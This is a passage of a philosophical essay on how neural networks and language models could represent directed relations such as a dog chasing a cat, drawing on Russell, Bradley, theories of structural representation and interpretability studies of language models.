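dog + chaser + chasing + chased + cat

Both chases still have the same vector, because the network has only the sum, which doesn't record that we wrote "chaser" next to "dog". Adding "chaser" looks like progress only because we read the written sum from left to right.

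According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Błażej Skrzypulec found a similar problem in vision. We easily distinguish a red square beside a green circle from a green square beside a red circle, although both scenes contain the same four features. A list of those features leaves out which colour goes with which shape.

The network's difficulty is mostly with the direction of the relation. If its later layers treat any features that are active together as describing one event, the sum of those features already functions as more than a list, but it still doesn't show who is chasing whom.

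Suppose the network activates the chaser's feature twice as strongly as the fleeing animal's. It represents the dog chasing the cat as 2·dog + chasing + cat, and the cat chasing the dog as dog + chasing + 2·cat. Both sums contain the same three features, and their relative strengths show who is chasing. This toy scheme would fail if something else, such as emphasis, also made a feature stronger, but it works as long as the later layers treat the animal with the stronger feature as the chaser. A fourth feature meaning "the animal with the stronger feature is the chaser" would be present in both sums, and it would be useless unless some part of the network already applied that rule.

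The chasing feature is still needed, because 2·dog + cat doesn't show whether the dog chased the cat or fed it. Bradley's regress doesn't establish that a relation sign must be absent or idle, since a sign can help represent a relation without being sufficient to represent it alone.

The network could have dropped the chasing feature and used a strength ratio of two for chasing and three for feeding, much as Jumblese uses different positions for different relations. It could also have kept the chasing feature and replaced the different strengths with "dog as chaser" and "cat as chased". The regress gives no reason to prefer any of these designs. It rules out only a system whose signs all mean the same whichever animal does the chasing and whose reader considers only which signs are present.

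## Can relations be reduced to features of the things related?

Bradley's regress begins with the assumption that a relation is something in addition to the things it relates. If a dog's chasing a cat consisted only of properties of the dog and properties of the cat, that assumption would be false, and a system could represent the chase just by representing those properties. Russell argued in 1903 that relations with a direction cannot be reduced this way. His argument about what relations are is strong, but it does less to rule out a network that represents them with features.

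### Russell's argument against two reductions

In *The Principles of Mathematics*, Russell traces philosophers' dislike of relations to an assumption that many of them make without noticing, that every proposition ascribes a predicate to a subject. Someone who assumes this can treat "a is greater than b" in two ways. The *monadistic* way, which Russell finds in Leibniz, ascribes one property to a and another to b. The *monistic* way, which he finds in Spinoza and Bradley, ascribes a single property to the whole made up of a and b.

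Leibniz discussed the ratio between a longer line L and a shorter line M. We can think of the ratio as belonging to L, or to M, or to neither in particular. He thought it couldn't belong to both, since it would then be a property "with one leg in one, and the other in the other". He concluded that the ratio, considered apart from both lines, is merely ideal, though useful to think about.

We could read "L is greater than M" as ascribing to L the property of being greater than M. Russell objects that this property has M in it. We can't leave M out, because "L is greater" doesn't specify what L is greater than, and M is probably greater than something too. Philosophers now call this kind of property a *relational property*. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, marriage is a relation between two people, while being married to Cleopatra is a property of one person, Antony.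 But we can't explain that property without mentioning marriage, so it doesn't let us eliminate the relation.

We could try to explain the relation between A and B using properties of each that don't mention the other. Say that A has a magnitude of 7 and B has a magnitude of 5. Then 7 has to be greater than 5, and this relation has a direction, just like the relation between A and B that we wanted to explain. If we give the magnitudes further properties, the same problem arises again. Russell thought Bradley's regress was harmless but this one was vicious, because its steps are meant only to explain what a proposition means, and none of them gets any closer to doing so.

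Having different properties isn't enough either. If A is red and B is green, each differs in colour from the other. Difference and sameness are both symmetric, so neither can show which of two things is greater.

One could object that "x is red and y is green" is not symmetric, since it is true of A and B in that order and false in the reverse order. But we can infer from this that A is greater than B only if we assume that red things are greater than green ones, so the direction comes from the rule for comparing colours. Russell anticipates this when he says that any points of difference between A and B would need a relation of their own, analogous to the original one.

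The monistic reduction is easier to refute. The whole composed of a and b is also the whole composed of b and a, so saying that it "contains a difference of magnitude" doesn't tell us which is greater. To find that out, we would have to look at how the parts are related. Similarly, a plain sum of the vectors for dog, cat and chasing doesn't show which animal is chasing the other. Russell adds that being a part of something is itself a relation with a direction, so monists who explain relations through wholes and parts rely on what they want to eliminate.

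Russell does accept a reduction for relations that are both symmetric and transitive, such as simultaneity. (A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds from x to y and from y to z, it also holds from x to z.) Two events are simultaneous when they share the property of happening at a certain moment. But this still leaves the relation of happening at a moment, which holds from the event to the moment and never the other way. Russell concludes that some *asymmetrical* relations like this one must be ultimate. He thought no satisfactory account of number, quantity, order, space, time or motion was possible without them.

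### Two mountains

The monadistic reduction still looks attractive in some cases. The Scottish mountain Ben Vorlich is 3,094 feet high and its neighbour Ben Vane is 3,002 feet high, so Ben Vorlich must be the taller of the two. A surveyor who had recorded the height of every mountain in Scotland wouldn't need to record separately which mountains are taller than which.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the source of the example, describes several ways to distinguish *internal* from *external* relations. In David Armstrong's version, a relation is internal if the non-relational properties of the things related necessitate it, and external otherwise. *Being taller than* is internal. The distance between the mountains is external, because exact copies of them could stand further apart. Chasing is also at least partly external, since the same two animals could be at opposite ends of a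 field, ignoring each other.

G. E. Moore, by contrast, called a relation internal only if a thing that bears it couldn't have existed without bearing it. Ben Vorlich's being taller than Ben Vane is external by this test, because Ben Vorlich might have been a lower mountain. Armstrong's definition is more useful here because it depends on whether a full description of each thing separately would settle how they are related.

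Armstrong and several others have concluded that internal relations are nothing in addition to the things and their properties, and Peter Simons says that there are no internal relations. The usual reply repeats Russell's point about magnitudes, that the heights of two mountains determine which is taller only because 3,094 is greater than 3,002. Without that fact, we could not explain why a mountain of the first height must be taller than a mountain of the second. So a relation remains, but it holds between heights instead of mountains. This still leaves fewer relations to account for, because one ordering of heights covers every mountain.

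Another reply distinguishes what makes a statement true from what the speaker says exists. The heights of Ben Vorlich and Ben Vane may be enough to make it true that Ben Vorlich is taller. But someone who says this is also talking about the two mountains, whose mere existence doesn't make the statement true. The speaker could likewise be talking about a relation, even though the relation doesn't make the statement true either.

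David Lewis noticed that distance, although an external relation, resembles internal relations in one respect. The natures of an electron and a proton taken separately don't fix the distance between them, but the nature of the whole hydrogen atom does, since any exact copy of the atom would have the same distance between its parts. Some philosophers have hoped to use this to replace distances with properties of wholes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a dilemma for this approach. If the atom is just the two particles, then copies of them could be any distance apart. If it is the two particles arranged in a certain way, then the arrangement already includes the distance, which therefore hasn't been replaced.

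### Are non-symmetric relations needed at all?

Both replies about the mountains still use a relation with a direction, since 3,094 is greater than 3,002 and not the reverse. Some philosophers doubt that the world contains any such relations. Their doubts begin with *converses*. The converse of a relation holds from y to x whenever the relation itself holds from x to y, as "is below" does for "is above". Plate (2022), in *Quo Vadis, Metaphysics of Relations?*, sets out three claims about converses that are each plausible but can't all be true:

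- Abelard's loving Héloïse is the same state of affairs as Héloïse's being loved by Abelard.
- Loving and being loved by are different relations.
- No state of affairs is an instance of two different relations.

In 1903, Russell in effect denied that "a is greater than b" and "b is less than a" describe a single state of affairs. He held that we draw a genuine inference when we go from the first to the second. As Plate recounts, by 1913 he had come to think that "before" and "after" are two words for a single relation, which has two *positions*, one for the earlier thing and one for the later. On this view, "x precedes y" has an order only because we have to write one symbol before another.

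Kit Fine named this kind of view *positionalism* and raised a difficulty for it. If being next to something also has two positions, there should be two ways for a to be next to b, but there is only one. Fine's own view doesn't use positions. He distinguishes Antony's loving Cleopatra from Cleopatra's loving Antony by how each compares with other cases. If we replace Antony with Abelard and Cleopatra with Héloïse, the first becomes Abelard's loving Héloïse and the second becomes Héloïse's loving Abelard.

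MacBride objects that Antony's loving Cleopatra would differ from her loving him even if nobody else had ever loved anyone. He also points out that substitution has a direction, since replacing a with b is not the same as replacing b with a. He thinks we should accept the difference between Antony's loving Cleopatra and her loving him without expecting anything more basic to explain it. Some philosophers still defend the 1903 view, including Scott Dixon, who argues that Fine's puzzle about converses need not be a problem for it.

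Dorr's *Non-symmetric Relations* takes the most radical position, that every fundamental relation is symmetric, and necessarily so. Dorr accepts that people love those who don't love them back, but denies that a predicate such as "loves" has to stand for a relation in the world.

In one of his arguments, Dorr imagines that particles have two magnitudes, charge and charge*, which always have the same value in our part of the universe. If one fundamental relation underlies comparisons of charge, another underlies comparisons of charge*, and each has a built-in direction, there must be a fact about whether the two directions are the same or opposite. Dorr thinks there is no such fact, because scientists could just as well have numbered charge* in the reverse order. The question wouldn't arise if every relation had a converse, because each magnitude would then have a relation in each direction.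 But someone who takes direction as basic would have to explain why a relation can't exist without its converse, and Dorr thinks they have no explanation.

Dorr also shows how much we can say with symmetric relations alone. Overlapping is symmetric, but we can use it to define being part of something, which is not. A finger is part of a hand if everything that overlaps the finger also overlaps the hand. For cases with no such definition, he imagines a world in which each ordinary thing has its own ghostly "shadow". We could then express that the dog chases the cat by saying that a symmetric relation links the dog to the cat's shadow. If the cat were chasing the dog, the relation would link the cat to the dog's shadow.

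The shadows aren't meant to be taken as real, but in a network, a conjunctive feature such as "cat as chased" could serve as the cat's shadow.

In *Symmetric relations, symmetric theories, and Pythagrapheanism*, Button (2022) also rejects the orthodox view that symmetric relations can't replace non-symmetric ones. He raises the possibility that the world is just a vast graph of unlabelled points, joined by lines without arrows. MacBride defends the orthodox view in *On the origins of order*. If Dorr and Button are right, Russell was wrong to think that some asymmetrical relations are ultimate. But they haven't reduced relations to properties of single things, because overlapping and being joined by a line are still relations.

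### What one-place predicates can't express

Logic sets an exact limit on what we can say with properties alone. Suppose a language has k one-place predicates, such as "is red" and "is heavy", along with "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some", but no word for any relation, including identity. Each predicate is true or false of a given thing, so there are 2^k possible profiles a thing can have, or four if there are two predicates.

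If a sentence of this language is true in some possible world, even an infinite one, it stays true when we keep one thing of each profile that occurs in that world and remove the rest. This is because anything we can express in this language about a removed thing is also true of the kept thing with the same profile. So any sentence that can be true is true in some world with at most 2^k things.

An endless strict order, such as the order of the whole numbers, meets three conditions:

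1. Nothing is less than itself.
2. If x is less than y and y is less than z, then x is less than z.
3. For everything, there is something that it is less than.

No finite collection of things meets all three conditions. If you keep moving from one thing to a greater one, you eventually come back to a thing you have already visited. By condition 2 that thing is less than itself, which condition 1 forbids. If some formula containing only one-place predicates could replace "x is less than y", the three conditions together would be a sentence that can be true, but only in infinite worlds. We have seen that the language has no such sentence.

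Adding identity to the language raises the limit, but only to r × 2^k things for a sentence with r variables. Adding predicates doesn't help much either. With a separate predicate for each height, such as "is 3,002 feet high", no two mountains of different heights would share a profile. But any one sentence contains only finitely many predicates, so no sentence could express in general what it is for one mountain to be taller than another.

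Short orders are another matter. Two predicates, P and Q, are enough to put four things in order. Write 1 if a predicate is true of a thing and 0 if it isn't, so that the four profiles are 00, 01, 10 and 11. We can then define "x comes before y" as:

(not Px and Py) or (Px and Py have the same truth value, and not Qx and Qy)

This formula contains no relation words and gives the right answer for every pair. But it still treats 0 as lower than 1 and gives x and y different roles, so it is not a counterexample to Russell. As with the red and green things, the direction comes from the rule for comparing features.

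### How many bits each thing needs

A network deals with only finitely many things, so features and a fixed rule for comparing them could represent any relation among those things. The important question is how much the features would have to record.

Suppose there are n items and the network describes each one with b bits. A later part of the network, the reader, applies a fixed rule to the descriptions of two items to determine whether the relation holds from the first to the second. The descriptions contain nb bits in total, so there are 2^(nb) possible sets of descriptions. Because the rule is fixed, each set yields just one relation.

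There are far more relations than that, unless b is large. Among n items there are n² ordered pairs, counting each item's pair with itself. A relation can hold or fail to hold for each pair, so there are 2^(n²) possible relations. For each relation to have its own set of descriptions, nb must be at least n², so each item needs at least n bits.

Slightly more than n bits per item is also enough. Each item can carry a row of n bits recording whether it is related to each of the n items. It also needs about log₂ n bits for its own number, which identifies its bit in other items' rows.

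A ranking is much cheaper, because each item only has to carry its place. Relations in which every item is related to exactly one other, as each country is to its capital, are cheap as well. For 1,000 items, the figures are:

| Relation among 1,000 items | Fewest bits per item | A scheme that works |
|---|---|---|
| Any relation whatever | 1,000 | A row of 1,000 bits and a 10-bit number |
| A ranking without ties | About 8.5 | A 10-bit place in the ranking |
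| Each item related to exactly one item | About 10 | The other item's 10-bit number and its own |

Ten bits are enough for a place or a number because 2^10 is 1,024. The lower figure for rankings comes from the number of possible rankings, 1,000 × 999 × 998 × … × 1, which is about 2^8,529. An arbitrary relation needs a million bits in all, while a ranking needs about ten thousand.

The long row of bits is a list of relational properties, such as "chases item 1" and "doesn't chase item 2". Each bit belongs to one item's description, but we can't say what it means without mentioning another item. The same is true of a 10-bit number that records which item this one is chasing, the kind of pointer that Wattenberg and Viégas discuss. Russell raised the same objection to "greater than M". The objection counts against a philosopher who wants to eliminate relations, but it isn't a problem for an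 engineer, because an item's features can record a relation even though their meaning depends on another item.

Height is a better candidate for a feature of one thing alone. We can measure Ben Vorlich without knowing that there are other mountains, and its height stays the same when somebody discovers another. Relations that we can work out from features like this are the easy cases, and there are relatively few of them.

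Instead of being in the items' descriptions, the million bits could be in a table that the reader has, with one entry for each pair. Each item would then need to carry only its 10-bit number. In a language model, such a table would have to be in the weights, so it could hold lasting relations but not who chased whom in a new story. But a story that mentions only a few chases needs far fewer bits than an arbitrary relation would.

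### Distances and angles between vectors

As with the mountains, the relations between vectors follow from the vectors themselves. Suppose a network represents the dog by the vector (3, 1) and the cat by (1, 2). The distance between these vectors is √5, or about 2.24, and the angle between them is 45 degrees. The network doesn't have to store either figure, because both can be calculated from the vectors. Distance and angle are therefore internal relations in Armstrong's sense, and a complete list of the vectors determines how they are arranged. The distance and angle don't determine the vectors, however, because rotating both vectors by the same amount changes them but preserves the distance and angle between them.

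The order of words on a page is an external relation, because a complete description of each word's shape wouldn't include it. When Sellars and Bergmann argued about names on a page, the arrangement therefore held information that the individual marks lacked. Distances and angles between vectors are determined by the vectors themselves, so they can't add information in this way. We still need to find out whether the network *uses* the arrangement or the individual vectors.

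Distance and angle have the limitation that Russell found in difference of colour. The dog's vector is as far from the cat's as the cat's is from the dog's, so a reader can't tell from distance alone which animal is chasing the other. Subtraction does have a direction, since the dog's vector minus the cat's is (2, −1) and the cat's minus the dog's is (−2, 1). Attention can have one too, because a token's query can differ from its key. The score for the query of "dog" and the key of "cat" can therefore differ from the score for the query of "cat" and the key of "dog".

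Two networks could have the same vectors for a dog and a cat but use them differently. One might compare the first numbers in the two vectors and treat the animal with the larger number as the chaser. The other might treat any animal whose first number is above 2 as a chaser, without comparing the animals. Given (3, 1) for the dog and (1, 2) for the cat, both networks identify only the dog as a chaser. Adding 2 to the first number in each vector gives (5, 1) and (3, 2). The difference between the vectors hasn't changed, so the first network still treats only the dog as the chaser, but the second now treats both animals as chasers.

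## When does a match of structure amount to representation?

In both of those networks, the dog's vector has a larger first number than the cat's, and the dog is doing the chasing. The arrangement of the vectors therefore matches the arrangement of the animals, but only the network that compares the two numbers uses the match. Some philosophers and psychologists hold that such a match can make one thing represent another. They have had to explain what else representation requires, because matches are very easy to find.

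### Shapes of states

The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman described one such match in "Second-Order Isomorphism of Internal Representations" (1970). They asked people to compare the shapes of fifteen American states in all 105 possible pairs, once from the states' names, which meant imagining the shapes, and again from drawn outlines. The two sets of judgements agreed closely.

Shepard and Chipman proposed a *second-order isomorphism*, a match between the relations among objects and the relations among their representations. If Colorado's shape is more like Wyoming's than like Florida's, then the representation of Colorado should be closer, in some way that matters to the brain, to the representation of Wyoming than to that of Florida. They thought researchers shouldn't expect an object to resemble its representation, and whatever represents Colorado in a person's brain is presumably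 not rectangular.

The judgements are only indirect evidence for this. They show that people remember enough about the states to compare them, but someone who remembered a list of facts about each outline, such as how many straight edges it has, might give the same answers.

### Lines and arrows

In "Fundamental Aspects of Cognitive Representation" (1978), the psychologist Stephen Palmer called a representation *intrinsic* if the relation among its vehicles has the same inherent constraints as the relation it represents. In an *extrinsic* representation, the relation among the vehicles doesn't have these constraints inherently, so something else has to impose them.

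Suppose someone draws a line for each mountain in Scotland, with longer lines for taller mountains. No line is longer than itself. If Ben Vorlich's line is longer than Ben Vane's, and Ben Vane's is longer than a third mountain's, then Ben Vorlich's is also longer than the third. "Taller than" has the same logic, so the lines can't show an inconsistent order of heights. Someone else writes down the mountains' names and draws an arrow from each taller mountain to each lower one. Arrows can be drawn in a circle, so this person has to follow a rule against it.

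Built-in logic is a disadvantage when the relation has a different logic. If a dog chases a cat and the cat chases a mouse, it doesn't follow that the dog chases the mouse, and the mouse might even be chasing the dog. Arrows can represent this pattern of chasing in a way that lengths can't. In a network, distances between vectors also have a built-in logic, since they are always symmetric. Attention scores are more like arrows, so training has to supply whatever logic the relation has.

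Dirlich, Freksa and Furbach (1983), in *A Central Problem In Representing Human Knowledge In Artificial Systems*, applied Palmer's distinction to artificial intelligence. They assumed that people create a symbolic representation by first forming an analogue one and then transforming it into symbols. If so, anyone who puts human knowledge into symbols is replacing lines with arrows and has to add rules for what the lines had guaranteed.

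### A map of three towns

The usual definition of a match of structure, as Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives it, starts with a set of vehicles and a relation V among them, and a set of things and a relation H among those. There is a *structural correspondence* if some function f assigns a thing to every vehicle, leaves no thing out, and meets this condition for any two vehicles x and y:

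V(x, y) if and only if H(f(x), f(y))

Suppose town A is 30 km from town B, B is 40 km from town C, and A is 50 km from C. On a map with a scale of 1 cm to 10 km, dots a and b are 3 cm apart, b and c are 4 cm apart, and a and c are 5 cm apart. Let V be the relation "less than 4.5 cm apart" between dots, and H the relation "less than 45 km apart" between towns. V holds between a and b and between b and c, but not between a and c. H holds between exactly the corresponding pairs of towns, so assigning each dot to the town with the same letter preserves the pattern.

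Two of the six ways to assign the dots to the towns, one dot to each, preserve this pattern. One is the intended assignment, and the other swaps A and C, which leaves b standing for the town in the middle. We can exclude the swap by also matching "less than 3.5 cm apart" with "less than 35 km apart", since the first relation holds only between a and b and the second only between A and B. Matching more relations leaves fewer assignments that fit.

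Distances alone can't distinguish a map from its mirror image. The mirror image has all the same distances, but a traveller who relied on it would turn left instead of right. To exclude it, the map needs relations with a direction, such as "above" to represent "north of" and "to the right of" to represent "east of".

The two relations needn't be of the same kind. Facchin, in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, gives the example of ocean charts, on which darker colours stand for deeper water.

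### Maps in the head

Frank Ramsey called beliefs maps by which we steer. Chris Swoyer explained how such a map would be useful in "Structural Representation and Surrogative Reasoning" (1991). Someone who wants to know how far town A is from town C can measure the distance between their dots and multiply by the map's scale, even though the answer isn't written on the map. The reasoner uses the dots as surrogates for the towns and then applies the result to the towns.

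Philosophers took up this idea to answer two questions, which Facchin separates: why a state of a brain or machine is a representation at all, and why it represents one thing rather than another. In 1989, Robert Cummins offered an answer to both by treating computation as simulation. When a shop's computer is in the state for 40 dresses in stock and receives the input for 3 sold, it moves to the state for 37, so its states change as the stock does. In 1996 he turned to maps to explain content. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie also used structure to explain content, but for them the structure was the whole space of activation patterns that a neural network can produce.

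William Ramsey was mainly interested in what makes something a representation at all. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he contrasted structural representations with *detectors*, which are states that a particular stimulus triggers. For example, a garage door's infrared sensor responds to an obstacle and stops the door. We can explain everything the sensor does by its causes and effects, so it's unclear what we add by calling its state a representation.

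A map seems to do more than match the structure of its territory. Facchin lists the four conditions for representation that Paweł Gładziejewski drew from ordinary maps. A map shares its structure with the territory, and the closer the match, the better its user does. The user can also consult the map away from the territory, and can find out that it is wrong by getting lost.

### Newman's objection

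In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman objected to Russell's view that we know the physical world only through its structure. He argued that to say a collection of things has a certain structure is to say almost nothing about it, apart from how many things it contains.

In the map of three towns, we can instead assign a to a spoon, b to a dog and c to the Moon. Let H be a relation that holds between the spoon and the dog, between the dog and the Moon, and from each thing to itself, but not between the spoon and the Moon. The map now corresponds to these three things exactly as it did to the towns. If any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation, there are 2⁹, or 512, relations among three things, and some relation will always fit the map. If a structural correspondence were enough for representation, every map would represent every collection of the right size.

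Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*, had to answer this objection because they claimed to have found a meaningful match between language models and brains. They compared models' vectors for words with brain scans of people taking in the same words, and learned a mapping from brain activity to each model's vectors. In one set of scans, from a Harry Potter text with 1,291 different words, the mapping's top ten candidates included the right word up to about a quarter of the time, compared with less than 1% for ten random guesses. Larger models generally gave better results.

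Li and colleagues reply that Newman's objection applies only to the claim that *some* relation or other matches. They had specified in advance that they would compare which words are nearest neighbours, and this relation was the same on both sides. A definition like the one for the spoon, the dog and the Moon could not have produced their result. They also endorse an older reply, which they trace to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, that a structural similarity can ground content if the system uses the relations.

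These replies impose different requirements, and the experiment meets only the requirement that the researchers specify the relation in advance. The experiment shows that the match isn't trivial, but the match could exist even if neither the brain nor the model used the distances between its representations. Li and colleagues point out that structural similarity is enough to build a bilingual dictionary from two sets of word vectors, but in that case the people building the dictionary are the ones using the match.

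### What it takes to use the match

Shea, in *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, defines a structural representation as a complex representation in which a relation among vehicles represents a relation among what those vehicles represent. This is close to what Wittgenstein said about "a" and "b" in remark 3.1432 of the *Tractatus*. But readers of a sentence know by convention which relation among the names counts. For brains and machines, Shea requires that the system *exploit* the correspondence. Among other things, the relation among the vehicles must affect later processing or behaviour.

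Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, divides this requirement into two conditions. *Causal sensitivity* means that later processing responds to the relation among the vehicles. The colours of neurons might happen to match a pattern outside the brain, but nothing in the brain responds to those colours. *Success relevance* means that the system succeeds at its tasks because of the match with the particular things it is said to represent. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responded to the distances between its activity patterns, the asteroids would have nothing to do with whether the frog caught flies.

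The favourite example of a structural representation is the rat's hippocampus, where *place cells* fire when the rat is in particular places. Cells for nearby places tend to activate one another. Before a rat sets off, the cells for places along its route may fire in the order it will visit those places. If the rat chooses the shortest route by picking the shortest chain of cells, it is using relations among the cells to learn about relations among places. Shea says that when one cell activates another, this then represents that the two places are near each other. Good evidence shows that the cells fire in sequence, but the claim that rats compare chain lengths is still a hypothesis about how they plan.

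Neighbouring cells in the primary visual cortex respond to neighbouring points in the field of view, so the cortex looks like a map. The hippocampus doesn't, because place cells that sit side by side don't generally stand for neighbouring places. Artiga notes that the visual cortex may have its layout only because short connections use less energy. If so, moving the cells while preserving their connections would leave vision unchanged, and the layout would represent nothing.

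He also describes a general test. If strengthening the match between the two relations makes the system more successful, and weakening it makes the system less successful, that is evidence that the system uses the match. Crickets have a cell that fires, say, 50 times faster when they hear a bat. Raising that to 100 times would change the relation between the cell's two states, but the cricket would escape just as often, because it only needs one state to go with bats and the other with silence.

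The test requires changing the relation while leaving each vehicle's connection to the world intact. This is awkward with vectors, because changing the distance between two vectors means changing at least one of them.

### Bees, thermometers and families of vectors

A honeybee returning from a patch of flowers performs a dance, and the more waggles the dance contains, the further away the nectar is. Similar dances therefore stand for similar distances, which is why some theorists have compared the dance to a map. Shea thinks this comparison is a mistake because the other bees respond to the number of waggles in a single dance. They never compare two dances, so the relation between dances does not affect where they fly.

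Shea says that the dances are *organised*, a term he takes from Peter Godfrey-Smith. In an organised family of representations, one systematic rule connects all the vehicles to what they represent, so that similar vehicles represent similar things. A bath thermometer that turns redder in hotter water is another example. Paul Revere's lantern signal, one if the British came by land and two if by sea, was not organised, because any other number could have meant "by sea" just as well.

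An organised family has practical advantages. The first bee ever to find nectar at 400 metres could still report it, and a dancer who gets the number of waggles slightly wrong sends the others to nearly the right place. Shea adds that organised families make computation easier. Suppose two neurons each fire at five times the number of objects they represent, one at a rate of 20 for four objects and the other at 30 for six. A third neuron that adds the two rates will fire at 50 and so represent ten. This works because all three neurons follow the same rule. But the relation between the first two neurons' firing rates doesn't represent anything about the two groups of objects.

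If a language model's vectors for "dog" and "cat" are close together, later layers will tend to treat the two words alike, which may be very useful to the model. But a layer can do this while processing one word at a time, as the bees do with dances. Similar vectors for similar concepts, or even vectors for phrases about water that are arranged like the corresponding temperatures, are therefore evidence of organisation but don't by themselves establish structural representation. Structural representation in Shea's sense also requires two vectors to be present together and a later step to respond to how they are related.

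A single set of vectors can represent things both through its organisation and through the relations between the vectors. Shea imagines a network whose vectors for different people lie along a dimension of dominance. Each person's position on it represents how dominant that person is, which is a matter of organisation. If a later layer compared two people's positions to work out who outranks whom, it would also be using the relation between their vectors.

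### Is there one kind of structural representation?

Artiga doubts that structural representations are a distinct kind in the way that their defenders claim. He shows that "using a structural correspondence" can mean at least five things, each stricter than the last:

| What the system has to do | An example that qualifies |
|---|---|
| Use the individual vehicles, with a structural match helping to explain why this works | A cricket's cell that fires faster when it hears a bat |
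| Use the relation among the vehicles too | A bee's learned link between yellow and nectar |
| Contain a part that responds to that relation | Neurons that fire in step when they respond to the same object |
| Perform several mathematical operations on the vehicles | An insect finding food by comparing its view with a remembered one |
| Use the vehicles when what they represent is absent | A rat rehearsing a route |

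Synchronized firing of neurons is a proposed solution to the binding problem in vision, the problem of recording which colour goes with which shape. When someone sees a yellow circle and a green square, the neurons for "yellow" and "round" would fire together, and those for "green" and "square" would fire together at other moments. In one experiment on a macaque, two neurons fired in step when a single bar crossed the areas they responded to, but not when two separate bars did. The role of synchronized firing is still uncertain.

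The sum of dog, chaser, chasing, chased and cat does not specify which animal has which role. Firing in step would specify this if "dog" fired in step with "chaser" and "cat" with "chased". Firing in step is symmetric, however, so the direction of the chase would still have to come from the separate representations for the two roles.

Artiga argues that defenders of structural representation face a dilemma. On looser definitions, some simple detectors qualify, so William Ramsey's contrast between detectors and structural representations disappears. Stricter definitions exclude detectors, but he suspects that the added conditions, rather than the shared structure, then explain why something counts as a representation. A rat's map may seem like a clear case of representation because the rat can use it to plan for places where it isn't, rather than because the map shares its structure with those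 places. The added conditions also don't reliably occur together. An animal's internal clock can run for days without daylight, so even a detector of the time of day can operate when what it detects is absent.

Facchin thinks philosophers use one name for several things. In a *structural map*, the parts of a single vehicle are related as the parts of its target are. In a *structural simulation*, such as the shop's computer, successive states of a computation match successive states of the target. In a *structural space*, the possible states of something like a thermometer are ordered as temperatures are. In *structural dynamics*, the times at which a detector switches on and off match the times at which its target comes and goes.

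In 2021 he argued that detectors share two of the essential features of maps, because every working detector matches its target over time and depends on that match. He now rejects this. The garage sensor does match the comings and goings of obstacles, but the match holds among many states at different times, whereas all the dots on a map of Europe exist at once.

Doubts about whether structural representations form a natural kind matter less for the question of how a system represents that a dog chased a cat. Even if they don't form one, the question of whether some part of a network responds to a relation between two vectors has a definite answer. Such a response is what Artiga's third definition requires, and his criticism doesn't suggest that this never happens.

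### Structural correspondence in language models

Williams asks whether structural correspondences could let a language model represent the world, even if it has only dealt with text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that such a model could not understand what words mean. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable, learns the patterns in the messages and begins to answer them, though it has never encountered the coconuts the messages mention. If a match of structure can ground content, the octopus's lack of contact with coconuts may not prevent it from representing them.

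Any match between a model and the world has a competing explanation. A model's vectors for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves, but the way people use colour words in text is presumably arranged like the colours too. The model may be relying on its match with the text, in which case its match with the colours is a side effect.

Williams relies for causal sensitivity on experiments with capital cities that Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick published in 2024. They found that models got from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a certain vector at certain layers, and that adding the same vector when the model was about to answer "China" pushed it towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams suggests that a model might compute the difference between its vectors for France and Paris and then apply it to Poland, which would make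 it sensitive to a relation between vectors, though he admits this is speculative. The result would be the same if the model had simply stored a vector for "capital of", which would be a relation sign.

Success relevance depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people heard about it. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but right about what people usually write. Williams argues that training determines which of these counts as success. Initial training rewards a model for predicting the next word, so "Warsaw" would still be a success. Developers then train many models further on people's ratings of their answers, and Williams thinks this can make truth part of the task. This may be too generous, because raters can reward only what they believe to be true, and raters who hadn't heard about the move would approve of "Warsaw".

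He proposes an experiment to separate the two correspondences. Text often pairs Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos, although neither city is the capital. Researchers could adjust a model's vectors to match either the real capitals or these common pairings more closely, and see which change improved its performance more. A model trained only to predict text might still do better with the real capitals, if it inferred the facts as a step towards predicting what people would write.

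The closest study to this experiment is a 2023 one by Chen and colleagues. They trained probes to read a place's latitude and longitude from a model's activations, then pushed the activations towards or away from the correct coordinates. Pushing them away made the model much worse at naming a city's country, and pushing them closer helped only slightly. Williams notes that they didn't compare this with the effect of disturbing a match with patterns in text. He concludes that language models could in principle represent the world through structural correspondences, but the evidence doesn't yet show whether they do.

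The study has another limitation under Shea's distinction. A model needs only Tokyo's own coordinates to say which country Tokyo is in, so the result could come from an organised family in which each city's vector records that city's location. Asking which of two cities is further north would better test whether the model uses the relation between their vectors.

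## How can a single vector record who did what to whom?

When a model compares the latitudes of two cities, it can keep each city's vector at that city's position in the text. But when it completes "The dog chased the cat, so the one running away was the", it computes the next word from the final-layer vector at the last token, so that one vector has to contain whatever the answer depends on.

If the vector for a dog is (1, 0) and the vector for a cat is (0, 1), their sum is (1, 1) whether the dog chases the cat or the cat chases the dog. The network therefore has to combine them in some other way to record which animal is chasing. Researchers have proposed ways to do this since the 1980s, some in response to a philosophical critique of neural networks.

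### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought is *systematic*, meaning that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain others. We don't find people who understand "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorised an English phrase book might well have gaps like that, because they would have learned each phrase separately. Fodor and Pylyshyn were ready to bet that animals are systematic too. It would be strange if an animal could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle, but never the one with the triangle larger than the square.

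Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, because the two thoughts have the same parts. Both contain the same representation of John, just as both sentences contain the word "John". They held that the connectionist networks of the time had only nodes that excited or inhibited one another, so a network could have a node for the first thought and none for the second. They conceded that a designer could always put in both nodes, but argued that the designer would still have to explain why nature produces only minds that can think both thoughts.

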